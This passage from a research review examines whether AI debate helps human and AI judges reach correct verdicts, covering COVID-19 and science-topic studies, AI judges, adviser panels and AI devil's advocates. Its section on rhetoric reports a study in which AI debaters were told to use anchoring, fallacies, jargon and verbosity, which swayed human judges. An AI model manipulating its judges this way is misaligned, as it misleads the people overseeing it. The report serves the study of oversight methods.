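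The study analysed 507 human judgments, but the headline gain in accuracy, from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, is based on 92 of them; the rest came from other arrangements. Of the 92 people, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched from right to wrong. If the debate had merely confused people into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to about 50 percent, but about half of the 38 people who started out right would have abandoned their answers, rather than 4.

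With a single adviser, people's accuracy barely changed, from 51.3 percent to 48.8 percent, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. After debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68.

Before this, participants had stated a general belief about the topic, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers wanted about half of the participants in each condition to start with the wrong belief. The split was often close to that already, and where it was not, they randomly removed responses from the larger group. The table compares the results by starting belief with those from the COVID-19 study.

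| Starting belief | Two opposing advisers, before and after | Single adviser, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| COVID-19, sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Science topics, right belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Science topics, wrong belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

On the science topics, debate raised accuracy by 24 points among people who started with the wrong general belief and by 8.5 points among those who started with the right one, so the 16-point average depends on how many people were in each group. If nine in ten readers had started with the right belief, the same subgroup results would give a gain of about 10 points, from 57.5 to 67.6 percent. If nine in ten had started with the wrong one, the gain would be about 23 points, but accuracy would reach only 47 percent. These figures are rough because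 neither subgroup's gain is statistically significant by itself. An official who knows her field would probably gain less than the average reader and finish with a higher score.

Debate corrected many of the people who started with the wrong belief, but as a group they were still right slightly less than half the time.

The study also tested whether reading a debate on one question helped another group answer a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Among people who were at least 85 percent sure after a debate, 75 percent were right, compared with 61.3 percent of everyone in the pooled sample, but only about a quarter were that sure.

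### Several human judges

An office could ask three officials to read the same debate. Carro and colleagues simulated this by combining people who had read the same debate into 72 artificial groups of three. A majority vote was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. With votes weighted in proportion to confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it, the best result in the human experiments.

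The researchers built these groups from data they had collected for other purposes, and the people in them never met. The researchers also ran real discussions, in which two to four participants talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussions and 62.2 percent afterwards. As with copies of a model, combining separate verdicts seems to provide most of the benefit of having a group of judges.

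### AI models as the judge

The official could have another AI model read the debate and send her only the verdict, but AI models have a mixed record as judges of debates. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5.2 improved as a judge after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 may have got worse. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, abandoned many correct answers after reading the debates, and its score fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

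The commercial models had little room to improve because they had already learned most of the facts and scored between 85 and 93 percent before reading anything. On these questions, asking a model directly would have been more reliable than reading a debate. A person who accepted Gemini 3 Flash's answer would have been right about 93 percent of the time, while people who read debates between two copies of a stronger model were right 57.6 percent of the time. Assigning sides hides the model's own answer, which was the most useful advice it could give here. Debate is meant for questions on which that answer can't be trusted, and this dataset contains few of them.

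The researchers also told models to start from a right or a wrong general belief, so that some judges would need correcting. When given the wrong belief, Claude Sonnet 4 held to it, and its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent after debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. The prompt told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so these figures may partly measure how each model handled conflicting instructions.

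Rahman and colleagues got better results when they assigned the AI judge a viewpoint. When GPT-4o judged debates using the background and COVID-19 beliefs of a human participant, it was right 77.3 percent of the time, or 78.5 percent if the debaters also knew that background. Without a persona it was right 69.8 percent of the time, about the same as the human participants. Only AI judges assessed a further set of claims about climate change. On both subjects, a single adviser arguing for a falsehood sharply reduced the judges' accuracy, while their accuracy was steadier with debate.

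Varying the judges may help more than varying the debaters' roles. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent when the judges deliberated. In panels that mixed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, it rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. In panels of copies, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority corrected theirs, and in mixed panels the reverse was true. But each judge in the mixed panels also had a different demographic persona in its prompt, so the difference could come from the vendors, the prompts or both.

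### When the judge can't see the evidence

Debate has helped most clearly when the debaters could read something the judge could not. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges who could not see the stories being debated reached up to 88 percent accuracy. Carro and colleagues trace the pattern through several studies. When passages were hidden from the judge, very short debates did not help, but longer ones did better than a single adviser. When nothing was hidden, debate often did no better than letting an AI judge answer directly. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) as finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

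Debaters in the hidden-passage experiments could win by quoting the text, which is simpler than settling a dispute about what a known text implies. The official's case falls between the two. She has access to the wiring diagram but has not read page 90 of the appendix, so a debater that points her to that page gives her information she lacked. Unlike the judges in those experiments, she can then check the page herself.

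### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

A debater can also win by means unrelated to the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a Brown University study that used four detective stories whose culprits are known. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of the 369 participants read one debate without having read the story, then chose the guilty person, with a small bonus for a correct answer.

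The researchers first produced a plain debate for each story. They then rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four devices:

- Anchoring places a favourable idea early, so that readers judge later evidence against it.
- Fallacies include false dilemmas and hasty generalisations.
- Jargon makes ordinary reasoning sound technical.
- Verbosity makes the argument longer.

A copy defending the chemical store might use jargon by calling the shared fuse "a common upstream protective element".

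Overall, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise have won half its debates would win about 59 percent. The estimates for the separate devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant alone, so the study doesn't show which device has the largest effect.

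The effect is probably larger than it would be in a random sample of such rewrites. The researchers tried each rewritten debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the side using the device and none moved the other way. They told the debaters to use the devices, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary debater would use them. Training debaters to persuade a judge could make the devices common.

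Only 30 percent of those who read a rewritten debate correctly identified the side with the device, and 11 percent identified the device itself. Those who identified the side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. But the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, and people may be more willing to call an argument manipulative once they have rejected it.

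Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. The order was fixed within each story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the gap may reflect their difficulty rather than an advantage in speaking first. The AI judge in the 2025 study of debaters' beliefs favoured the second speaker. An office can keep the order from consistently favouring one side by having both sides write at the same time and varying which one the reader sees first, as Carro and colleagues did.

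Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who cited other things, such as motive. The stories may have been written so that physical evidence identifies the culprit, but the result still fits the advice that the official should check the fuse before she judges how well the arguments are written.

### How the three results fit together

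The studies of COVID-19 claims and science topics compared people's accuracy before and after a debate, and both found that it improved. The Brown study compared plain debates with manipulated ones and did not record people's verdicts beforehand, so it can't show whether its debates helped anyone. These results are compatible because opposing arguments can improve people's accuracy on average even though an argument's style also sways them towards the side that uses it.

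The gains from debate are modest enough that a rhetorical effect of this size could erase them. If only the false side in the COVID-19 debates had used such devices, and they had lowered accuracy by 8.6 points there too, accuracy would have ended at 61.5 percent, slightly below where it began. This is only an illustration, since detective stories differ from medical claims. The effects might have cancelled out if both sides had used the devices equally well, but Liu and colleagues did not test that.

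The two positive studies may have benefited from well-matched debaters. Each used copies of one model with nearly the same instructions, so neither side had a systematic advantage in skill. An office could preserve that balance by limiting the length of arguments and banning unexplained technical terms. Nobody has tested whether such rules protect human readers.

None of the three studies included a condition in which people spent the same time reading a neutral account of the evidence for and against each answer, so some of the gain from debate could come from seeing both cases, which wouldn't require an opponent.

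### When advisers disagree without being told to

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied 348 people who received advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. The advisers were simple prediction programs, each right 70 percent of the time, and GPT-4o turned their reasons into sentences. The advisers disagreed because each had learned from a different sample of the data, not because they had been assigned sides.

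People made better decisions with three advisers than with one on the income task (73.7 percent compared with 70.6) and the dating task, but there was no significant difference on reoffending. Five advisers were no better than one on any task. When people's first answer was right but all three advisers disagreed with it, they kept it between 21 and 42 percent of the time, depending on the task. If one of the three agreed with them, they kept it between 60 and 75 percent of the time.

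When people started out wrong and the majority was right, however, the lone dissenter made them less likely to switch to the right answer. On income, they switched 46 percent of the time when the panel was split, compared with 90 percent when it was unanimous. With five advisers, a four-to-one split still improved people's decisions, but a three-to-two split did not.

This supports the official's worry about three copies that all recommend approval, since people find it hard to resist unanimous advisers. But a copy that always objected would weaken good advice as well as bad.

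Showing people a disagreement doesn't guarantee that they will use it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system combined one assessment based on an image with another based on written attributes. When the two assessments conflicted, showing them separately made little difference to how often people followed correct advice (69.4 and 68.8 percent), although the researchers had expected it to help most in these cases. When the assessments agreed, showing them separately raised this rate from 70.8 to 80.0 percent but also made people less likely to override wrong advice.

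### AI devil's advocates in human groups

The official may also take the decision to a committee. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of AI devil's advocates with 350 people in 120 groups. The groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from a separate AI model that the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data. The devil's advocate, built on GPT-3.5, argued against either that model's advice or the group's majority view. It either posted three criticisms at the start or joined the discussion throughout.

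Accuracy improved only with the advocate that attacked the AI's advice and replied to people during the discussion. The evidence for this is thin (p = 0.047, with four versions tested). The improvement came mainly from ordinary cases, not from those involving Black defendants with few previous offences, where the AI's advice was worst. So the advocate helped least with the bias a critic would ideally expose. Groups with this advocate also rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, although they had performed best.

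In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger improvement in a hidden-profile task. They asked 414 people, in groups of three, to pick the best of three candidates for a university post by pooling what each member knew. An AI facilitator that didn't know the answer could summarise the discussion, prompt quiet members, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too early. It sent its messages either to the whole group or privately to individual members.

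All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent) without the facilitator and in 26 of 46 (56.5 percent) with either version of it. Members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate when the facilitator addressed the whole group, compared with 1.7 without it.

The devil's advocate may have contributed little to this gain, because most participants also received summaries and the experiment had no version without the advocate. The groups with a facilitator also sent about 60 percent more messages expressing agreement and were more likely to vote unanimously. The experiment counted a group as a failure if only two of its three members chose correctly, so part of the gain may come from persuading the last member, which is closer to building consensus than to preserving dissent.

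*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examines AI support for junior group members who might not dare to object. The study placed 96 people in 24 groups, each with three seniors and one junior, for tasks such as choosing whom to promote to team leader. In one condition, an AI system regularly posted its own counterarguments. In another, the junior could also privately send it objections, which it reworded and posted as its own.

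The AI's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and raised satisfaction. Relaying the juniors' objections anonymously increased their participation but left them feeling less safe and less satisfied. Lee and colleagues studied safety, engagement, satisfaction and workload, so their results don't show whether the groups made better decisions.

In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to improve a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. After a first draft, some students reviewed their work unaided, some followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people affected, and some faced an AI agent that voiced those people's objections. The researchers adapted the written steps from the agent's prompt, so they could compare the agent with similar written guidance.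 Most studies of devil's advocates lack this comparison.

Students who used the agent and students who followed the written steps both reported more reconsideration and made more improvements to their designs than students who worked unaided. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the procedure, which an office could put on one sheet of paper. The agent's group did produce and discard more ideas than the group with written steps. However, the task had no correct answer, and making more changes doesn't necessarily produce a better design.

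### One model on both sides or two vendors' models

None of these experiments compared people who heard one model argue both sides with people who heard models from two vendors argue opposite sides. Carro and colleagues came closest in a later stage of their study. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude, some participants talked with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, each of which defended one of the answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which could easily be due to chance. The study had no matching group that talked with two copies of one model.

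An official could plausibly decide better or worse after hearing models from two vendors than after hearing two copies of one model. The second vendor's model might make a correct case that both copies would miss. But one vendor's model may also be more persuasive, in which case the official would tend to favour its side whatever the facts. Two copies are the cheaper option and have the advantage of equal skill. An experimenter could correct for unequal skill by having each pair of models argue every question twice, swapping sides the second time.

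The test would need far more people than these studies recruited. If people were right 60 percent of the time with copies of one model and 65 percent with models from two vendors, an experiment would need nearly 1,500 judgments in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The main debate result for copies of Claude used 92 judgments. The experiment would also need enough questions that the first model gets wrong when asked plainly.
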